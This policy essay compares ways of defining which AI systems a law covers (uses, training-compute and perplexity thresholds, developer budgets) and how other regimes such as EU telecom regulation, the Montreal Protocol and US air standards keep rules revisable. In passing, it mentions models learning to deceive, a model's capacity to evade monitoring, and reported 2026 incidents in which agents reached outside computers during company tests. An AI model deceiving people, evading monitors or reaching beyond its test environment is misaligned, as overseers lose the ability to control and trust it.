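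Use-based rules can also cover too much. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs and services. They think an employer might have had to write one to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could fix most of this, but it is harder to answer their other objection, that some dangers, such as a model learning to deceive people, arise during training and users can do little about them.

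### Thresholds for training computation

The usual argument for a compute threshold is practical. Among models of the same type, those trained with more computation tend to be more capable, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. Computation is also fairly easy to measure, and small developers cannot afford enough of it to reach the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can track scarce chips and energy to see which companies are planning larger training runs.

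Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort. They set three conditions: rules about use must be impractical for the risk in question; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits must outweigh the harms. Their main candidate for such thresholds is catastrophic harm, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, because punishing the culprit afterwards would be too late. This is a large concession, since most laws with compute thresholds are meant to prevent catastrophic harm.

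These thresholds do almost nothing about discrimination or surveillance, which don't require an advanced model. They also go out of date in two opposite ways. One is that more and more models exceed them. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

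Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose training a model with a worrying ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today. If researchers find a way to do it with a tenth as many, the next such model will need only 2 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. Another tenfold improvement would put it below both. The same threshold can therefore cover hundreds of unremarkable models and miss a dangerous one.

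In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Its example is the price of answering exam questions, which reflects the cost of running a model rather than training one, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly a training threshold becomes outdated. It does suggest that an ability only a few people can afford at first soon becomes affordable to many more.

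Training computation has also become a worse guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It does better when given more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the most advanced models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

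Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that produced artificial training data, or the part of a training run that a developer had to repeat after a failure. Counting would be harder still for a model that keeps learning after its release. A legislature could answer all of these questions, but developers would then have a reason to choose whichever method kept them just below the threshold.

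Politics can influence the threshold too. Ebers reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the EU's threshold. Lobbying can't fully explain the number, because the late cut from 10^26 to 10^25 brought the threshold closer to both companies.

### The dispute over perplexity

A law could measure what a model has learned instead of how much computation went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

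Suppose a sentence continues with two words, and the model had given the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. To get the perplexity, multiply the probabilities, take the square root because there are two words, and turn the result upside down:

1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4.

The model did about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model would score lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call loss.

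Perplexity has a clear advantage over training computation as a measure of models, because a more efficient training method may reduce the computation used, but the model's better predictions will still show up in its perplexity score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point, although the commenter was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

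On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a measure for setting shared limits on how capable AI may become. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They proposed an agreement among developers rather than a legal category, but a legislature could use the same measure.

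Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply welcomed the data but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on an index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

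The size of that gap may not mean much. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI ability in equal units, as degrees measure temperature. This doesn't undermine Kaplan's argument, which only requires the two models to be ranked in the right order.

The other drawbacks concern how companies would respond. Kaplan thinks a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to cause unintended behaviour. He would track loss together with the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the evidence about GPT-4.5 and o3 does not depend on trusting either company's motives. Pachocki had also suggested using other measurements alongside loss, so the two sides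 may disagree less than they appear to.

A perplexity threshold would also become outdated. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as among the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the same of the leading companies' private models, but if it were true of them, a fixed perplexity limit would admit more capable models every year.

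### Rules for developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. In their sample text, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then apply to everything the company does at the frontier, including how it tests models and protects its secrets. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

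Some who favor regulating developers compare AI with medicine and banking. Nothing a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory makes that pill more dangerous, so regulators can approve it as a product. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing and running their models after release.

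Rules that classify developers cover dangers that rules for uses or models miss, such as a spy stealing a training method or a company running hundreds of small models together, each too small to cross a compute threshold. They would also avoid much of the EU's difficulty with models that stay inside the company, because the duties would not depend on selling anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of trigger to need fewer changes, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. That seems right, but falling costs would affect this trigger too. If an ability that took $1 billion of research to develop costs $100 million to reproduce a few years later, a smaller company could have it without spending enough to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan also deliberately exclude narrow AI, so their proposal would not cover a start-up's hiring tool.

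California and New York now use both a model's training computation and its developer's size to decide which rules apply. Under California's SB 53, as Maldonado summarises it, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally required a model to have cost at least $100 million in computation, and it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

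Using revenue instead of spending changes which companies the rules cover. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a very advanced model and have nothing to sell yet. It would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold but escape California's strictest rules until it had enough revenue. An established company with a popular chatbot would probably meet both tests.

### Scales with adjustable thresholds

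*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed categories of any kind suit AI agents badly. It proposes measuring each system on three scales: how much authority it has over decisions, how independently it works, and how clearly someone is responsible for it. Regulators would set thresholds on those scales and move them as evidence accumulated. Lenders already do something similar when they score borrowers on a continuous scale and raise the passing score in a recession.

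Suppose a law required full testing of an agent that ranks job applicants once recruiters changed fewer than 5% of its shortlists. At first they might change 30%. As they came to trust the agent, or got busier, the figure might drop to 3%. The law would then require full testing even though the agent's software and marketing hadn't changed. Such a rule would catch a real problem. Engin and Hand note that some credit-scoring tools sold as decision support ended up making the decisions.

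However, the figure would be easy to misread. Recruiters might leave a shortlist unchanged because it was good, and an employer could have them make trivial changes to stay above 5%. Someone would also have to collect the data from every employer. And a chatbot that explains how to attack a power grid could score low for both authority and independence, because a person makes and carries out every decision.

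The scales should go out of date slowly, since people will care who made a decision whatever the technology. The thresholds would need regular adjustment, but Engin and Hand warn against moving them too often. A company that designs a product for one threshold needs some assurance that the threshold will still apply when the product is ready.

### Biased hiring and a large cyberattack

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise legislators to identify the harm first, and then whoever is best placed to prevent it. The party best placed to prevent biased hiring is quite different from the one best placed to prevent a large cyberattack.

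A use-based rule suits discrimination in hiring. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and an agent shortlists eight men and two women, the employer can see the gap and knows the job's requirements, so it can check whether there is a good reason for the difference. The company that trained the model might know only that someone asked it to rank 200 documents. That company also could not easily have prevented the problem, because fairness depends on the job and researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of it, many of them incompatible. A very simple program can discriminate too. The employer will still need information from the companies that supplied the software.

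Use-based rules may not prevent cyberattacks, because the user may be the criminal, and someone who ignores the law against hacking will also ignore a duty to write an impact assessment. The victims have usually never dealt with the attacker or the AI company. The developer, however, can test a model's hacking ability before release, block suspicious requests and stop thieves from copying the model. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents reached outside computers during the companies' own tests, so there was no customer for a use-based rule to apply to.

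The three kinds of rule would cover different products:

| Product | EU-style rule for hiring | Model rule at 10^26 operations | Developer rule at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up's small tool for ranking applicants | Yes | No | No |
| A small company's office agent, built on another company's model | Depends on how the company presents it | Only the underlying model, if it is large enough | Only the model's developer, if it spends enough |
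| A large developer's unreleased model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | No | Yes, if the rule applies before release | Yes |
| A large developer's small model that is good at hacking | No | No | Yes |
| A small company's small model that is good at hacking | No | No | No |

Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, also separates regulating the use of AI from regulating the development of frontier models, and thinks the second is much harder because compliance is difficult to verify. Judging by the table, replacing the AI Act's use-based rules with model or developer rules would probably leave the hiring tool uncovered without solving the problem of the office agent. Keeping the use-based category but relying less on the seller's description would be more promising for that agent.

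### How a threshold can lock in

Technical thresholds can be hard to change as well. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the figure of 10^26 when no model on the market had reached it. California legislators used it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and critics objected that it was a poor guide to danger. The governor vetoed that bill, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. SB 53 and New York's law still use the figure, and Maldonado reports that an Illinois law and a draft federal bill do too.

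By March 2026, when New York's legislators were rewriting their definition, reasoning models had shown that training computation was an incomplete measure. The legislators still kept the 10^26 threshold and removed the provisions that differed from California's. This looks like a coordination effect, since developers can follow one definition in both states and would lose that advantage if one state adopted a better definition alone.

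That comes closer to the third test for lock-in than anything about the EU's hiring category, because California's earlier choice created the benefit of matching it. But legislators may have had other reasons, such as pressure from companies that wanted fewer models covered. The number might also be easy to change if California changed its own first.

Rules that classify developers could create groups with an interest in keeping the classification. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. Its staff and members would have a stake in who counts as a frontier developer. If dangerous models later came mainly from smaller companies, existing members might resist giving those companies a vote, or might welcome rules that raised the smaller companies' costs.

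## Designs that have kept other regimes open to revision

Uses, training computation and company budgets can all turn out to be poor ways of classifying AI, so it matters who can change a classification and how hard that is. In other fields, some legislators have let officials alter a list or a date without a new law, and others have made laws expire unless renewed.

### Europe's list of telecom markets

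US regulators spent two decades arguing over which of two statutory definitions covered broadband. The EU had to deal with broadband at about the same time, but in 2002 its legislators chose to have the Commission keep a list of telecom markets that may need special rules. The Commission can replace the list without a vote in Parliament.

National regulators then study the listed markets in their own countries. They check whether any company has significant market power, which roughly means that it can ignore its competitors and customers. If one does, the regulator can impose duties on it, such as letting rivals use its lines at a fair price.

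The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2020/2245* (2020) explains the test for putting a market on the list. The market must meet all three criteria:

1. New companies face high barriers to entry, and the barriers are likely to last.
2. The market is not moving towards effective competition within the period under review.
3. Competition law alone could not deal with the problem adequately.

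Suppose one company owns the only fibre lines in a small town. A second network would cost too much for the number of customers, and nobody plans to build one. A competition authority could punish the company for abusing its position, but the case might take years, and a rival needs access now. The market meets all three criteria. If two other companies later build networks there, the market will probably no longer meet the second criterion, and the regulator should not impose these duties.

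The criteria don't mention copper, fibre or any other technology. The Commission can also redraw the markets themselves, and *A review of telecom markets in the EU* gives the reason for doing so periodically, which is that rapid technical change could soon make the definitions obsolete. The list has become much shorter:

| Year | Markets on the list | What the Commission dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 18 | |
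| 2007 | 7 | Most retail services, such as phone calls |
| 2014 | 4, or 5 counting local and central access separately | Fixed phone lines and the market for starting calls on them |
| 2020 | 2 | Central access to broadband networks, and the fees for connecting calls to fixed and mobile phones |

The 2014 cuts followed changes in how people made calls. EUbusiness' *Telecoms* (2014) lists the Commission's reasons, including the growth of internet calls and mobile phones. People were also buying packages in which the phone line mattered less than the broadband and television.

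National regulators can keep rules in an unlisted market that still meets the criteria, so deregulation is less complete than the shrinking list suggests. BEREC (2025), the body that brings together Europe's telecom regulators, reported that 13 of the 27 member states still regulated central access five years after it left the list. Fourteen still regulated the fees for connecting calls to fixed phones. The Commission had been able to drop those fees from the list because a separate EU regulation capped them, so the EU cap partly replaced national regulation.

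Local access, the last stretch of line to the customer, is the more important of the two markets still on the list. Twenty-two countries regulated it in September 2025, but 11 of them did so only in some areas. A regulator can therefore remove duties in a city with several networks and keep them in the countryside.

Regulators can also reimpose rules they have withdrawn. According to BEREC (2026), Romania's telecom regulator, ANCOM, withdrew all the duties it had imposed in the local access market in 2015. It later found that in 5,894 localities, home to 4.6 million people, DIGI was either the only provider of fixed internet access or the market leader, with a total share above 97%. The European Commission expressed serious doubts about regulating DIGI there and opened an in-depth investigation. According to ANCOM, the Commission eventually accepted that the measures were justified. MLex's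 *DIGI Romania faces new obligations to boost broadband competition* (2026) reports that ANCOM imposed them on 19 May 2026. Romania brought back regulation without any change to EU law.

The system leans towards deregulation, though. According to the 2020 list, the eventual aim is to leave telecom markets to competition law alone. Aphaia, a consultancy, called the process "pre-programmed" because it rests on the assumption that these markets become competitive over time. Romania's case shows that this assumption doesn't always decide the result. BEREC also warns that new technology can reduce competition, since switching off an old copper network removes a rival to fibre. BEREC's members would lose some of their work without the list, but the number of countries that still find a dominant company supports their case for keeping it.

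On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace much of the existing law. The Parliament and the Council must both agree to it, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act* (2026). Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act* explains that the proposal keeps the three criteria and most of the familiar steps, although some had wanted to abolish this kind of regulation. JD Supra's *Digital Networks Act And CSA 2.0* reports that it also keeps the five-year cycle of market reviews.

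Current law requires the Commission to publish a list, but under the proposed Digital Networks Act it "may" do so. The International Bar Association's *The Digital Network Act proposal* describes the list as an "on/off" switch for the whole system of access rules, so if the Commission stopped publishing one, it would weaken the system without repealing it. The proposal was still at an early stage in Parliament in late October. Loi (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, reported that the lead negotiator, Michal Kobosko, had presented a draft report and that committee amendments would come next.

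### Forbearance and two-yearly reviews in the United States

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996, whose definitions caused the broadband dispute, also gave the FCC the power of forbearance. The FCC must stop applying a rule or a section of the Act to a telecom company or service if doing so is consistent with the public interest and the provision isn't needed to keep prices and practices fair or to protect consumers. Congress wanted the FCC to drop rules that promoted competition once they had achieved their purpose, according to *Forbearance What Congress Intended* (2007), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front.

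Any telecom company can ask the FCC for forbearance, which means that the agency stops applying a legal provision. The FCC explains that it has a year to decide, plus three months if necessary. If it fails to act, the company gets what it asked for. This happened in 2006, when the commissioners split two to two over a Verizon petition about broadband for businesses. Verizon's rivals sued, but a court ruled that there was no FCC decision for it to review. The US Code also bars states from enforcing a provision that the FCC has stopped applying.

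The number of successful petitions would be a poor measure of how often forbearance removes rules, because one petition may concern a single city and another the whole country. In 2009 Qwest asked for relief from several rules in the Phoenix area. The FCC refused because it saw too little evidence of competition, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. Core Communications, a smaller phone company, asked the FCC to drop four rules, and the FCC dropped two. Core sued over the two rules that the FCC had kept, BellSouth sued over the two it had dropped, and both lost, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. By contrast, the FCC's 2015 broadband order exempted broadband from more than 700 rules.

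The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Riding Off Into the Regulatory Sunset* criticizes the FCC for often declining to apply rules to one company in one place instead of across a whole area of regulation. Commissioner Michael Copps had the opposite worry, that industry too often drove the process. In one response, the FCC required companies to file complete petitions and bear the burden of proof (FCC 2009).

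Congress also ordered the FCC to review its telecom rules in every even-numbered year from 1998, and to repeal or change those that competition had made unnecessary. These reviews seem to have achieved less. The phone rules that the FCC deleted in 2025 had remained in place through roughly a dozen scheduled reviews, even though a court had struck them down about 25 years earlier. The heading of the FCC's *Petition of USTelecom for Forbearance Pursuant to 47 U.S.C. § 160(c)* (2019) includes a case from the 2000 review, which suggests that the agency took 19 years to deal with a question raised in that review.

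The difference probably arises because a petition comes from a company that will benefit, and the company wins if the FCC does nothing. In a general review, no particular party is waiting for an answer, and inaction leaves an outdated rule in place.

Forbearance also could not solve the main problem with the 1996 Act, because the FCC could remove duties from a category but could not rewrite the category or create a better one.

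### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their production and use of CFCs, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The science was still developing, so the negotiators included a fast procedure for some changes to the treaty and a slow one for others.

An adjustment changes how quickly countries must cut a chemical that the treaty already controls. Any party can propose one, and the others must receive the text at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party without national ratification, normally six months after official notice.

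An amendment is necessary for anything larger, such as adding a chemical, and it binds only the governments that ratify it.

The parties used adjustments to speed up the end of CFCs in developed countries:

| Decision | What developed countries had to do |
|---|---|
| Original treaty, 1987 | Halve CFCs by the late 1990s |
| Adjustment, 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| Adjustment, 1992 | End them by 1996 |

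The London meeting of June 1990 used both procedures. Its adjustment to the controls on CFCs took effect for every party in March 1991. Its amendment, which added chemicals such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, took effect in August 1992, and at first only for the governments that had ratified it.

The slow procedure mattered most when a new problem fell outside the treaty's original subject. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Controlling HFCs required an amendment, so Micronesia and Mauritius proposed one in 2009. The parties agreed on a version in Kigali in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. An AI law with the same two procedures could move a threshold within a year or so, but it would still need the slow procedure to cover a kind of system its drafters had not imagined.

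The treaty also requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs at least every four years. A government that wants a faster timetable can therefore cite evidence from a report that the other parties also commissioned.

Conditions favoured these arrangements. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest could sell the substitutes. Governments also agreed on what they were measuring, since a tonne of a particular gas is the same everywhere. Countries would find it harder to agree on how to measure an AI model's abilities, as the dispute over perplexity shows.

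### Laws that expire and reviews that change little

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters therefore have to win a vote to keep it, even if reformers lack the votes to repeal it. A review clause is weaker because it requires someone to examine the law but leaves it in force whatever they find.

Legislators can still renew an outdated category. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. A formula applied this requirement to places that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. The formula was to last five years, but Congress renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. Congress added newer election data in the first two renewals and left the formula unchanged in the last two.

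By 2006 the newest figures in the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula were from 1972. Congress renewed the formula anyway, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. Using new data would have forced Congress to decide which states to add or release, which could have lost the bill some support. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down because it relied on such old information. The sunset clause had required Congress to vote on the formula four times, but did not require it to update the data.

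The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, with some new safeguards, and gave the other two a later expiry date. It renewed those two several more times. They lapsed in 2020 because the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension, so an expiry does not always mean that legislators decided a law no longer fits.

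Two well-known laws are too few to show how often expiring laws are renewed unchanged. Few legislators also wanted to be blamed for letting the protections in either law lapse. An expiry date on a technical definition might attract less attention, which could make the definition easier to update or easier to renew without thinking.

Sunset clauses also take up a lot of legislative time. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. About a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990.

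The evidence on reviews is more systematic. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for cases in which American regulators had re-examined their existing rules. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all ordered agencies to conduct such reviews. Only Bush's 1992 order, which gave agencies 90 days, led to a public account of the results, and an economist who had advised on the effort found it "difficult to pinpoint specific changes". In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration. The office put 23 of them in its top category, but it had evidently abandoned the process by 2004.

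McCray and colleagues also found six policy statements in which agencies promised to review rules every two, three or five years, but they could not confirm that any agency had done so. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had carried out its plan to ask the public regularly for the "worst three" rules.

### Planned adaptation

McCray and colleagues reserve the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which someone has committed in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

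Of the 32 initiatives examined, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, five qualified. More than half were ruled out because nobody could confirm that they had happened or because they changed only minor requirements. A few agencies changed rules without trying to learn how the old ones had worked. Others learned how their rules were working but didn't revise them. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case of the agency using them to adjust a rule.

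| Programme that qualified | What prompts a review | Who assesses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | A five-year deadline set by Congress | Research staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and outside scientists |
| Aviation safety | Accidents and near misses | An independent investigation board |
| Medicines | Reports of harm after approval | The drug regulator, in a weak form of the method |
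| Human nutrition | At first a cycle of about five years, later whenever sponsors paid | Panels of the National Academies |
| Animal nutrition | New research, when sponsors pay | Panels of the National Academies |

The air quality programme is the most relevant to AI because the EPA changed both what it measured and how much it allowed. It first regulated all particles in the air, because the concern was visible black smoke. Studies then linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, so the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. If it had only lowered the original limit, it would have kept measuring particles of all sizes instead of the ones linked to the most harm.

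Congress helped by paying for a ten-year research programme, with outside advice on what evidence the next reviews would need. The stakes were high because, by one estimate, the Clean Air Act accounted for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and particle controls for 90% of those, or about two-thirds of the total.

The EPA still missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But opponents could enforce the deadlines because they were written into a statute, whereas they could not enforce a president's general instruction to review old rules.

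The aviation system has no schedule, since a crash can prompt an investigation at any time. The investigators once belonged to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. After cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight, critics accused the FAA, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the investigators' recommendations. Congress made the investigation board independent in 1975. The board has since issued well over 10,000 safety recommendations for all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

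All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide on the rule. This makes it harder for an agency to protect its earlier decision by interpreting the evidence in its own favour. The medicines programme was weaker partly because it relied on busy doctors to report side effects, and reporting one could mean admitting that a treatment they had chosen was doing harm.

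Planned adaptation also needs steady funding. The National Institutes of Health paid the core costs of the human nutrition reviews until 1995. After that, the organisers had to find sponsors for each review, and a 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies.

IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that applied the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. The aviation version may suit AI better where products change every few months, because a five-year cycle could miss several generations of them.

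### Technology-neutral drafting

Legislators can also try to write rules that won't need revising. Technology-neutral rules describe what a product does or what effects it has, without naming the technology it uses. EU telecom law adopted this approach in 2002, so the same access rules could cover copper and fibre.

The Commission wanted the AI Act to be technology-neutral for the same reason, and much of it is. A tool that ranks job applicants falls under the hiring category whether it runs on a simple statistical model or the latest language model. A company can't leave the category by changing the software, and legislators don't have to update it for each new method.

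In 2023 France, Germany and Italy used the principle to argue against special rules for the most capable models. They said the Act should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. If they had won, the Act would have barely covered the models behind ChatGPT.

By 2025 this had become the basis of a wider critique of technology neutrality as a way to future-proof the Act. On this view, the chapter on general-purpose models made the law more durable by covering products that the original categories missed, even though it singles out one kind of technology. Wording should therefore be judged by whether it will widen or narrow the law's coverage as technology changes. Another objection is that neutral terms are often vague, which leaves standards bodies, companies and officials to decide what they mean, with less public debate than a parliament would allow. Neutral rules can also adapt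 too slowly if larger or more independent systems carry risks that simpler ones don't.

Meyers and colleagues, also writing in 2025, worried about the opposite danger, that computation thresholds would tie the law to one way of building AI. The two positions are compatible, because a law may need a chapter on general models even if it would be unwise to include a threshold that nobody can change quickly.

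Neutral wording also doesn't guarantee a good fit, because drafters can avoid naming a technology and still build in assumptions about how people will sell and use it. The definition of intended purpose mentions no technology, yet it fits general assistants badly. The American definition of a telecommunications service applies "regardless of the facilities used", but people still argued for 20 years about how it applied to broadband.

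### What revisability costs

A company that expects a rule to change has less reason to invest in following it. Suppose it spends €30,000 on testing a product under one category. The testing costs €6,000 a year if the category lasts five years but €15,000 a year if it lasts only two, although the company may be able to reuse some of the work. McCray and colleagues suspect that firms often prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing and disrupts their plans.

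Officials have similar reservations. They told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. An agency that keeps changing its rules can also look weak, and enforcing a rule seems unfair if the agency may soon relax it. Planned adaptation usually came from Congress rather than the agencies, as one would expect if the people closest to a rule find revision disruptive.

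Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. When the Commission began to revisit its telecom list in 2025, three associations of German network companies urged it to keep the list. ANGA, BREKO and VATM (2025) wrote that no competitor of Deutsche Telekom could operate without this kind of regulation. Their members depend on access to Deutsche Telekom's network, so they had a strong reason to argue this. Newman (2025), in *EU telcos to see delay in market access recommendation from EU Commission*, reported that the review was also delayed because officials needed more time to evaluate market studies and consultation responses.

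The Digital Networks Act has reopened older arguments. Loi traces one to 2012, when large telecom operators began asking for payments from the companies that send the most internet traffic. The Commission raised a similar idea in 2023. Kobosko's draft now includes a category for companies responsible for at least 2% of traffic to EU users at peak times, with compulsory dispute resolution that could lead to payments. Loi writes for a project of the technology trade association CCIA, some of whose members might have to pay, but the history still shows how a rejected proposal can return whenever legislators reopen a law. Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act* reports that mobile operators also want the EU to withdraw overlapping rules on privacy and net neutrality, while a coalition of internet rights, media and consumer groups wants the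 net neutrality rules to stay unchanged.

Small organisations may do worse when rules are repeatedly reopened. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups avoid reopening rules because they would have to fight better-funded companies each time. A permanent rule protects a group that won once, even if the rule no longer fits very well.

A power to improve a rule can usually also be used to weaken it. The EPA's reviews tightened some air standards and relaxed others. Forbearance can only reduce duties. Even the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which have mostly brought deadlines forward, allowed a few extra uses of older chemicals in 2018, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment. A legislature could permit changes in only one direction, but officials then could not quickly move a rule the other way if it proved too strict or too lax.

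### What the successes have in common

The telecom list, the Montreal adjustments and the American air standards changed more, and more usefully, than the general reviews did. In each case the legislature or treaty fixed the aim and let someone else change the details:

| Regime | What stayed fixed | What could change quickly | What forced a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU telecom list | The test of market power and the three criteria | The list, and duties in each country or locality | Periodic market reviews |
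| Montreal Protocol | The aim of protecting the ozone layer | Timetables for chemicals already covered | Regular meetings and expert assessments |
| US air standards | The duty to protect health | Limits, and which particles to measure | A deadline that courts would enforce |

In these regimes, decision-makers also get new evidence when they consider a revision. National regulators study their markets before acting, the Protocol has expert panels, and the EPA consults outside scientists. The FCC's reviews were scheduled every two years but came with less of the pressure that a petition or lawsuit creates. The Voting Rights Act set a date for expiry, but Congress could renew the old formula without replacing the data in it.

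These regimes also allowed small changes. Romania could regulate DIGI in 5,894 localities without reopening the rules for Bucharest, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol could change the phase-out date for one gas. A smaller change disrupts fewer people who have relied on the old rule, so it should be easier to make under the switching-cost model described earlier.

However, most of these changes left the underlying concept in place. The Commission cut the telecom list from 18 markets to two but kept market power as the basis for regulating them. HFCs needed a new amendment because they did not count as ozone-damaging chemicals. Only the particle standards clearly changed what was measured. This suggests that a term like "intended purpose" may be harder to revise, since it is closer to a founding concept than to an entry on a list.

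The successes may also look more instructive than they are, because people write about regimes that adapted well and forget many that did not. The survey by McCray and colleagues partly corrects for this by reporting the 27 of its 32 candidates that did not qualify. But colleagues and officials had suggested many of the candidates as promising, so the share of all American regulatory programmes that would qualify is probably lower than five in 32.

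Luck could also explain part of the record. The Commission was able to shorten its list because mobile phones and internet calls gave people alternatives to the old phone companies. Governments were able to phase out CFCs sooner because manufacturers had found substitutes. If the substitutes had been expensive or had not worked, the parties would have had the same adjustment procedure but much less reason to use it.

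## The revision powers built into AI laws

The EU AI Act, like the Montreal Protocol, has quick procedures for some changes and a slow one for others. The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own, and it can add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. But only a new law can add an area to that list or create a category for agents.

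Osborne Clarke's marked-up text contains these routes as they stand after the 2026 amendments:

| Route | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | How officials interpret the Act |
| Code of practice | Experts and companies, with help from the AI Office | How providers of general-purpose models meet their duties |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The technical methods that give a presumption of compliance |
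| Delegated acts | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Uses within the eight areas, some exemptions, and the threshold for systemic risk |
| Legislation | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Anything in the Act, including its definitions |

### Guidelines, codes and standards

The Commission can update its guidelines whenever it thinks this is necessary, and national governments can ask it to. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before their providers' duties began. Those guidelines treat training with more than 10^23 operations as a sign that a model producing text, images or video is general-purpose. The Commission can change that figure on its own, but it needs a delegated act to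 change the 10^25 figure in the Act.

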